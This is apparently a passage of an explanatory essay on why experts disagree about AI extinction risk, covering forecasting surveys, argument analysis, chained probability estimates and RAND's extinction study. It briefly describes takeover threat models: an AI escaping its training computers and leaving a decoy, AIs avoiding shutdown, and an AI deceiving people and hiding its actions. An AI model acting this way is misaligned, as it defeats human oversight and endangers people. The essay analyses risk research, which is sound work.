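This has to be so, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it already. The crux is useful because it will leave her less uncertain. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. Her entropy is 0.811 now. It would be 0.335 if the crux happened and 0.878 if it didn't, for an average of 0.769. She therefore expects to lose 0.042, or about 5% of her uncertainty. An oracle who told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it, so the crux is worth about 5% of an oracle.

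The corresponding skeptic puts P(doom) at 1%, and would raise it to 3.37% if his crux happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The crux has a 20% chance of happening and is just under 10% as informative as an oracle. At least half the people in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as an oracle, or more.

The institute also scored cruxes by how much they would narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. One of the highest-scoring was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

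Most cruxes can't do much better, as the arithmetic shows. Suppose a doomer puts P(doom) at 20%, and would raise it to 30% if testers found the dangerous abilities or lower it to 10% if they didn't. A skeptic puts it at 1%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap is 19 points now, and would widen to 24.5 after a finding or shrink to 9.5 without one. Each person's two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely that person thinks each outcome is, must average to their current estimate. The doomer must therefore give a finding a 50% chance, and the skeptic 10%. Using the average of those two forecasts, 30%, the expected gap is 0.3 × 24.5 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 14 points.

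The expected gap narrows in this example only because the two disagree about what the testers will find, so each expects the test to change the other's mind. If they agreed on the odds of every near-term event, no such event could be expected to bring them closer, unless it made them swap positions. The groups in the study did agree about much of the near future.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes for both. Both groups would therefore probably see an impressive or disappointing new model as weak evidence about whether the doomers are right. One strong crux was whether others in a participant's own group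 would change their minds. This might be conformity, but it is also reasonable to suspect that trusted colleagues who change their minds have learned something.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with well-being below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlighted that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

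This doesn't mean the skeptics agree with Yudkowsky. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100, which is over 20 times the skeptics' estimate for extinction or collapse by then. Much of their 30% must therefore come from later centuries or from harms that leave people alive. The question changed both the timescale and the outcome, so we can't tell from the two medians which change did more to bring the groups closer.

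Timing is clearly part of the disagreement, though. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics expected people to stay in charge long after machines became very capable. Some of them thought that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

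Several skeptics were also uneasy about their own low estimates of the risk, though these were far below Yampolskiy's near certainty. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Taking arguments apart

People who know they are being studied may argue more carefully than usual. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) instead examined ordinary interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which scientists and technology executives talk for two or three hours at a time. They used two language models to separately break each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third to resolve differences between the two results. The revised version of September 2026 covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026.

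The models extracted 2,597 chains of reasoning. The median chain had five premises and the longest had 15. 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Skeptics who complain about missing steps are therefore right about a lot of AI talk, including their own side's. But many unstated premises are harmless, such as the premise that human extinction would be bad.

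The study also uses language models to classify premises as unstated, and the result depends on the method. In the study's first version, 96% of chains had an unstated premise. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the newer chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with model-written summaries, so they could have missed errors in the summaries.

Truong and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They then separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root disagreement. This table compares the kinds of premise speakers used with the kinds at the root of their disagreements.

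| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over cause and effect or predictions. Few were over values, which counts against the idea that skeptics care less about humanity or that doomers care less about progress. The result covers people who agreed to a friendly interview with one host, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Some of the arguments are also old. Ten speakers said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and any who said so in 2018 might not say it now.

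One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving one design after another. He expects machines to become as smart as a cat before they become as smart as a person, which would let developers add guardrails along the way. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run without a bug for a century or more.

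The models found seven disagreements between the two men and traced them to three underlying ones. The first was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the other disagreements followed from it. The second was whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones. The third was whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

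Even so, the two men may be answering different questions. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee safety forever. People fly even though nobody can guarantee that a turbojet will never fail. Yampolskiy also needs the premise that a single failure would be fatal, which is why the disagreement about second chances matters so much.

The investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed about which arguments deserve consideration. Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky described an AI that finds security holes in the computers training it, escapes to a machine that nobody is watching closely, leaves a decoy behind and improves itself. His scenario answers the objection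 that the risk has no mechanism, but only partly answers Andreessen's objection about testability, since people could test whether an AI finds security holes but could not safely test the rest.

### Who argues at greater length

Truong and colleagues also compared the structure of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. The researchers suggest that pessimists may feel obliged to argue at greater length, which would fit a debate in which skeptics keep asking doomers to spell out the steps in their argument.

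The data give this only weak support. The difference is statistically significant, even after allowing for the topic and the speaker's profession and gender, but it amounts to about one extra premise for every three arguments. It also comes from conclusions about every kind of AI risk, so a guest who was pessimistic about deepfakes was counted in the same group as Yudkowsky. The models assigned one to three topics to each of 1,943 conclusions, and only 209 of the resulting 3,215 labels were for existential risk. Nobody asked the speakers how obliged they felt to explain themselves, and the difference could have other causes. Perhaps Fridman questions pessimistic guests more closely, or pessimistic conclusions take longer to explain.

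In the best-known pairs, the optimist made the longer argument. LeCun used 15 premises to Yampolskiy's 8, and Andreessen used 10 to Yudkowsky's 7. In the study's first version, optimists also relied less on claims about cause and effect, but that difference disappeared in the revision. The remaining difference is that pessimists' arguments are slightly longer overall, for unknown reasons.

### What larger surveys add

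For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of AI safety. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker claim than saying extinction is likely.

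Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas like it. Field concludes that AI safety advocates should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but people who worry about a danger also read more about it, so the concerned experts may have been worried before they learned the concepts. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had read a great deal about AI risk and stayed skeptical, so unfamiliarity may explain why some experts are unconcerned, but not all of them.

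AI Impacts' largest survey of researchers received 2,778 replies in late 2023. People often quote its results alongside the institute's, although the questions were different.

| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues | extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% |
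| Skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues | extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% |

The tournament also asked about the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for one caused by AI was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, both several times higher than their estimates for extinction.

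AI Impacts got inconsistent estimates by changing the wording of a question. It asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, but the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. People make similar mistakes about compound events in laboratory experiments. If a few added words can double the median, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys means very little.

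Forecasts on one of the tournament's questions can already be checked. The experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters said 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, the more skeptical group, were further off. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to distrust them on extinction, because the skeptics in the later study expected very capable AI this century anyway.

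### The cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap to different expectations about four things: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. The first is mainly a disagreement about dates, which time will settle. LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about the second when LeCun described AI as something engineers design and Yampolskiy described it as something that emerges from training they don't fully understand. Truong and colleagues found the same division throughout the debate on existential risk.

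Pinker and Cristianini both press the third point. Doomers have given it less attention than the others, and tend to think that an AI with decisive power would find a way. The fourth point changed the views of several concerned participants in two months, so opinions on it may be the easiest to shift, in either direction.

The two groups also disagree, more fundamentally, about which reasoning to trust. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and it was readier to follow a theory to its conclusion. Events by 2030 could not disprove either starting point. But most skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views in a way theory hadn't, and concerned participants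 said that several more years without any would reassure them. Both groups made their forecasts before the AI incidents of 2026, which some participants might now count as evidence.

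## Whether multiplying probabilities along a chain misleads

Skeptics distrust long arguments largely because they think that if extinction requires several uncertain steps, those steps are very unlikely to all happen. One way to estimate the probability is to list the steps, assign a probability to each and multiply. People who have tried this for AI disagree about the numbers, and Yudkowsky thinks the method itself usually gives answers that are too low.

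### Two itemized estimates

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the fullest attempt to estimate the risk by multiplying probabilities along a chain, while he worked at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from more power, and beats the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy. This is labelled "strategic AI" in the table. Carlsmith asked whether six things would all come true by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had.

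| Premise, if the ones above it hold | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic AI at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Nearly everyone loses power to such systems for good | 40% | 5.4% |
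| That loss counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the six premises. Small increases could account for the rise. If he raised each of the first five by a seventh, so that 65% became 74% and 40% became 46%, the product would roughly double.

His 5% includes outcomes in which people lose power for good but stay alive, so it is not a probability of extinction. It also leaves out the risk that people use an obedient AI as a weapon.

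The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog got 2.6% in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed things that might prevent a disaster and multiplied the chances that each would fail, much as Cappelen and colleagues do with survival stories. Harms went through the list with him to make sure he had understood it. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% chance that people never build AI able to seize power. If they do, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe enough, and if that fails, a 70% chance that better alignment methods work. If those fail too, he saw a 60% chance that people notice the danger in time and shut the systems down. Finally, he gave a 20% chance that even a hostile superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity. The chance that all five safeguards fail is

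0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The two estimates differ more than they seem to. Carlsmith's runs only to 2070, while Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that his covers any time up to the very distant future. If Carlsmith's first two premises hold, the probabilities he gives the other four multiply to 9.9%. If someone builds AI able to seize power, the other four probabilities from Bentham's Bulldog multiply to 2.9%.

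Someone who multiplies the probabilities and gets a low risk of extinction may still worry about it. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that, by his estimates, you are much more likely to die because a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone than in a car accident, and he urged readers to work on alignment.

### The chain rule

Both men relied on the chain rule, which is a theorem of probability. For three events, it is

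P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

It is easy to forget that each probability in a chain must assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a flight has a 20% chance of leaving late, and a passenger has a 50% chance of missing her connection if it does. The chance that both happen is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If she instead used the share of people who miss that connection on any day, say, 12%, she would get 2.4%. That is far too low, because the 12% includes days when the flight left on time.

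In a long chain, small differences in the probability of each step make a large difference to the probability of the whole chain. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 35%, but if each has a 98% chance, it is 82%. In conversation, people would call both 90% and 98% "very likely", and nobody has good enough evidence about AI to tell them apart.

How the steps depend on one another can matter even more. Suppose all the jelly beans in a jar are the same color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. The chain rule gives this answer by multiplying 1/3 for the first bean by 1 for each of the others. Treating the draws as independent would mean using 1/3 for all 100 beans, which gives about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

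Engineers have to watch for the same mistake. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines near Java. If each engine had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, all four would fail together once in 10 quadrillion flights. But the plane had flown into volcanic ash, which stopped every engine. (The crew restarted them and landed safely.)

The steps towards an AI catastrophe are probably somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. Suppose a woman thinks two pictures of AI are equally likely. In the gloomy one, each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in the cheerful one, each has a 30% chance. She would therefore give any single step 60%, and multiplying six of those together gives 4.7%. But the whole chain has a 53% chance in the gloomy picture and a 0.07% chance in the cheerful one, so her estimate should be the average of those, about 27%.

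She went wrong by not learning from the earlier steps. The first step is three times as likely in the gloomy picture, so if it happens, she should consider that picture three times as likely as the other. Her probability for the second step then rises to 75%. If that step happens too, she should give the third 84%, and so on through 88%, 89% and 90% for the rest. Multiplying all six probabilities gives the correct 27%, almost six times her first answer.

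Real people may well have such general pictures in mind. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others a high probability too, but the sample was too small to show much.

Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. An AI that did a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments, and Carlsmith thinks serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans. That is one reason he gave only a 40% chance that damage on this scale would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Someone who corrects for dependence therefore has to check its direction at each step, and can't assume the correction will raise the final probability.

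### The multiple-stage fallacy

About ten years ago, Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages, multiplying their probabilities, and getting a result that is much too low. His main example came from the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump roughly even odds at each stage, which came to about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

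Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that Silver was wrong. But Silver later wrote that he had acted like a pundit and that his early estimates of Trump's chances hadn't come from a statistical model.

Yudkowsky blames three errors, which Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes in full and then disputes. The most important is failing to update on the earlier stages having happened. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver considered the last months of the race, he pictured the candidate as he was in 2015, not as someone who had already been winning for months. Knowing the chain rule doesn't fully prevent this error, because people update less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience it.

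People also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. If a traveler can get to Paris by train or plane, the chance that the trains are running isn't the chance that she gets there.

The last error comes from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Someone uncomfortable going above about 80% will get a low answer for any event with enough stages. A skeptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding stages, even if he lets his opponent choose the numbers.

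Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog made all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had already addressed the fallacy, saying that he estimated each probability assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms replied that a person can intend to update on the earlier failures and still update too little.

Changing two of the numbers shows how much this matters. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, then alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and he might have to lower the chance that better methods work. If those fail as well, people are probably in a hurry or can't see what is wrong, so they may also be worse at noticing near misses. Lowering both chances to 40% raises his result from 2.6% to 7.8%. He could answer that an early failure would make researchers try harder, which is possible. But the extra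 effort would have to make up fully for the bad news, and this seems optimistic to me.

Harms also objected that Bentham's Bulldog justified his doubts about individual steps by taking an "outside view", judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. To show how this can go wrong, Harms imagined splitting the next hundred years into single years. A 99% chance of surviving AI in any given year might sound reasonable, but it implies a 63% chance that humanity perishes within the century. A long chain can therefore produce a high P(doom) as easily as a low one, depending on whether it consists of conditions for survival or steps to disaster.

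Harms's complaint about missing routes is partly about what the 2.6% covers. It covers only misaligned AI, and Bentham's Bulldog gave about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, including misuse. Quoting the 2.6% as Bentham's Bulldog's whole P(doom) therefore understates it about fourfold. Harms also named routes that the five stages don't handle well, such as a single hostile system with a terrible weapon in a world where most AI is friendly, or people slowly losing out to machines that work better and cheaper.

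Harms's charge that Bentham's Bulldog chose middling probabilities out of timidity is the weakest of the three. Bentham's Bulldog gave 70%, 70% and 60% to the stages that matter most, but someone who was simply unsure would give similar numbers. To show that he was being timid, Harms would need evidence that the right numbers are more extreme.

### In defense of multiplying

The chain rule is true, so using it can't be a fallacy in itself. If an itemized estimate is wrong, at least one of its probabilities is wrong or the estimate leaves out a route to the outcome. A critic should be able to identify the error. Calling the method a fallacy makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake.

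Yudkowsky cited Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of how multiplying probabilities misleads. Kaufman objected that a footnote had made clear that each of his numbers assumed the earlier steps had gone right. He said he had looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much to the probability. He also said he hadn't been trying to make cryonics look bad, since he had hoped it would work and had decided beforehand how likely it must be for him to sign up.

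He conceded some of the criticism, agreeing that it is very hard to imagine having seen several earlier steps happen and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. In his first attempt, his "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

Kaufman still thinks the method usually helps, and pointed out that businesses use it all the time. An online shop can estimate its sales by multiplying the share of visitors who look at a product, the share of those who put it in their basket and the share of those who pay. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But the shop can measure each share from past visits, and there are no past superintelligences to provide similar data. Kaufman also noted that two examples from Yudkowsky can't show whether the method does more harm than good, and asked readers for others. Without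 more examples, we can't say that such estimates are usually too low, only that they can be.

Carlsmith argues that estimating a claim's probability without splitting it into steps can also mislead. "AI will escape our control and kill everyone" sounds like a single event, but it requires every step of the standard argument. Someone who immediately gives it 30% may be overlooking how many things have to happen. Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some things do require many conditions.

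He also checked whether the number of premises had affected his answer. A version with three premises, given probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, comes to about 4.6%, close to his original result. He admitted that this wasn't much of a test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Carlsmith is frank about how unsteady his estimate is. He thought it slightly understated the total risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since some catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the six premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He had a sense that predictions of this type are generally wrong, but he also knew that most of the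 people he discussed AI with were already worried about it, and that this had probably affected his judgment.

### Many routes with one cause

Doomers sometimes respond to multiplying probabilities along a chain by saying that there are many ways for AI to kill everyone and only one of them has to work. If there are ten independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

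Combining the chances of many routes to extinction as if they were independent can mislead as much as doing so for the steps in a long chain. Suppose ten routes all need an AI that has escaped control and wants to get rid of people, and the chance of such an AI is 11%. If it existed, each route would work about nine times in ten. Each route then has about a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 11%. If we know only that each of the ten routes has a 10% chance, the total could be anything from 10%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 100%, if exactly one of them must happen.

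Most AI extinction scenarios share a cause. Engineered viruses, hijacked nuclear weapons and armed drones are different ways to kill people, but in the usual story each depends on a hostile AI that people can't stop, so adding another weapon to the list raises the total probability only a little. A route that doesn't need a misaligned AI, such as deliberate misuse, raises it more. That is why the 8% from Bentham's Bulldog matters more to his total than a longer list of weapons would.

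Doomers can also misuse multiplication. Some of them argue that dozens of things will change when AI becomes able to defeat humanity, and that developers would have to get every one right on the first try. If there are 24 such changes and developers have a 95% chance with each, they have only a 29% chance of getting them all right. For a 90% chance overall, they would need 99.6% with each, which sounds unrealistic. But these figures hold only if the outcomes are independent, and a single method might succeed or fail at nearly all of the changes. By the same reasoning, computers would never have drawn convincing pictures, because a program has to get hands, shadows, birds and perspective right. Programs learned those things together, although they could fail many times without hurting anyone.

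### Averages and typical cases

Carlsmith used a single number for each premise. In the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Alex Bates replaced those numbers with ranges and found that the typical result was well below the average one.

Suppose, for example, that each of six premises is equally likely to have a true probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. This gives 64 equally likely combinations. Their average product is 4.7%, but the median is only 2%, and 42 of the 64 are below the average. A few combinations with much higher products, including one at 53%, pull the average up. The results are lopsided because a product is high only when nearly every number in it is high.

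A skeptic can fairly conclude from this that we probably live in a world where the danger is lower than the average suggests, but that doesn't give him a reason to lower his P(doom). If he can't tell which of the 64 combinations is the real one, he should act on the average. Most houses never burn down, but their owners still pay for insurance based on the average loss. The result is a better argument for research, because finding out which kind of world we live in could greatly change a person's estimate.

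The calculation also assumes that the uncertainties are unrelated. If one underlying fact makes all six premises either 30% likely or 90% likely, the average probability of the conclusion is 27%, as it was for the woman with two pictures of AI. Carlsmith tried a similar calculation and warned that it missed some of the correlations between his premises.

### How people judge compound events

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, studied how people judge the chance that several things all happen, or that at least one of them does. People chose between gambles on drawing a red marble from a bag. One gamble was an even chance of drawing red. Another was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, which has a 48% chance. A third was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which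 has a 52% chance. Most people preferred the seven in a row to the even bet, and the even bet to at least one in seven, which is the reverse of the order of their chances. They seem to have kept their estimates too close to the 90% and 10% chances of drawing red on a single try.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed these gambles in 1974 and concluded that people are too confident that a plan with many steps will succeed, and worry too little that a system with many parts will fail. People may therefore overrate the chances of an AI's plot to take over the world, which would need many steps, and may also overrate human control over AI, which is a system with many parts.

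Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, studied why people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. She tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge them. A single correction is therefore unlikely to work for everyone. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which it cannot be.

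In the most famous experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a very bright, outspoken 31-year-old who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When the researchers asked another group which they would bet on to win $10, 56% still made the mistake. Doctors made the same mistake about symptoms. On average, 91% of them ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

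Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in forecasts. One group of students gave an average chance of 2.2% to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America the next year. Another group gave 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California, although that is only one way such a flood could happen. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, 115 participants, mostly professional forecasters, judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Those who considered only the break gave an average of 0.14%, while those who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave 0.47%.

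These results support the skeptics' suspicion of good stories, because adding a plausible cause made people think an outcome more likely when it should have done the opposite. They also support multiplying, because the people in Bar-Hillel's study knew the chance of each draw and still misjudged the chance of the whole series, which multiplication would have given correctly.

Other experiments show that people's estimates depend on which possibilities are listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram gave 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the starter, the ignition or vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. The second group should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but gave only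 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. *Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a cause to be more important when it was split into two branches. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations for why people move too little probability to "all other" when a branch is removed.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this splitting effect in 1994 by asking students how likely a random death in the United States was to have a particular cause. The students gave natural causes 58% on average, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. For the same reason, people who list the ways AI might kill everyone and estimate each one separately will probably get too high a total, as will people who do this with ways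 to survive.

None of these experiments directly tested Yudkowsky's claim that itemized chains give answers that are too low. To test it, researchers would need many events that people had split into stages and whose true frequency was known. But his point about middling numbers is at least plausible. If the right answer is 98% and someone's guesses contain random error, they can be far too low but at most two points too high, so they will be too low on average. In a chain of ten steps, those errors would multiply.

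### Which camp the errors favor

Every one of these errors can help either camp, depending on what a person puts in the list.

| Error | How it lowers P(doom) | How it raises P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating linked steps as independent | The list contains steps to disaster | The list contains conditions for survival |
| Leaving out alternatives | The missing ones are routes to disaster | The missing ones are ways to survive |
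| Splitting an outcome and adding up the parts | The parts are ways to survive | The parts are routes to disaster |
| Trusting a detailed story | It describes how people keep control | It describes how an AI takes over |

In practice, long chains help skeptics more than doomers, because skeptics are usually the ones who ask for the steps to extinction and multiply their probabilities. Doomers benefit more from detailed stories and long lists of ways to die. Doomers can be right that skeptics' products are too low, but this isn't evidence that P(doom) is high. If Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6% should have been 7.8%, his error would be serious, but the corrected estimate would still be far from Yudkowsky's view.

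### Rules for a fair decomposition

Anyone who wants to split the argument for extinction into steps can avoid most of these errors by following a few rules.

1. Choose the event and the date before the numbers. Someone who wants to turn Carlsmith's estimate into a probability of extinction has to add a step for whether everyone dies. Someone who doesn't want to stop at 2070 has to raise his 65% for whether people can build strategic AI.

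2. At each step, say why the earlier ones would have happened. If the likeliest reason is that alignment turned out to be very hard, the remaining numbers should describe a world where it is very hard.

3. Make a separate step only where there is separate evidence. "The AI hides its goals" and "testers fail to notice its goals" are nearly the same event, and someone who gives each of them 50% has probably counted one doubt twice.

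4. Give "everything else" its own probability, both for routes to disaster and for ways to survive. Since people gave "all other problems" with a car less than a third of what they should have, it is sensible to make this number larger than feels natural.

5. Work out the chance of survival from its own list of conditions, and check that it and P(doom) add up to 100%. A person who answers 50% to everything will get a P(doom) of 1.6% from six steps to disaster, and 98.4% from six conditions for survival. If her two answers are anything like that far apart, she has learned how much the framing matters and very little about AI.

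6. Report the result for low and high inputs as well as for the best guess. Carlsmith's range of about 0.1% to 40% is in a footnote, but it tells a reader more about the state of the evidence than his 5% does.

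## What happens when an extinction scenario is spelled out

Ng and Cristianini asked for an explanation, and a probability for each step doesn't explain how that step would happen. Several groups tried to explain it in 2025. RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could physically kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a story about an AI doing so, and the AI Futures Project wrote another with dates. A group of academics described a catastrophe in which no machine seizes power.

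### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study, considered AI doom a less real concern than pandemics or nuclear war. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to kill them all. They defined extinction as the death of every human and asked only whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

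Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, which sets a very high bar for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

By this standard, nuclear war probably isn't enough. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The team also found no plausible way for an AI to get past the existing constraints on the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), that finding holds only "at present", because it depends on strict safeguards in the command systems. Governments could weaken those safeguards by giving AI a part in the decision to launch.

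The team couldn't rule out extinction from engineered disease. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the pandemic. An AI would have to find and kill them while the power stations and data centers it ran on were losing their staff.

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

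They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

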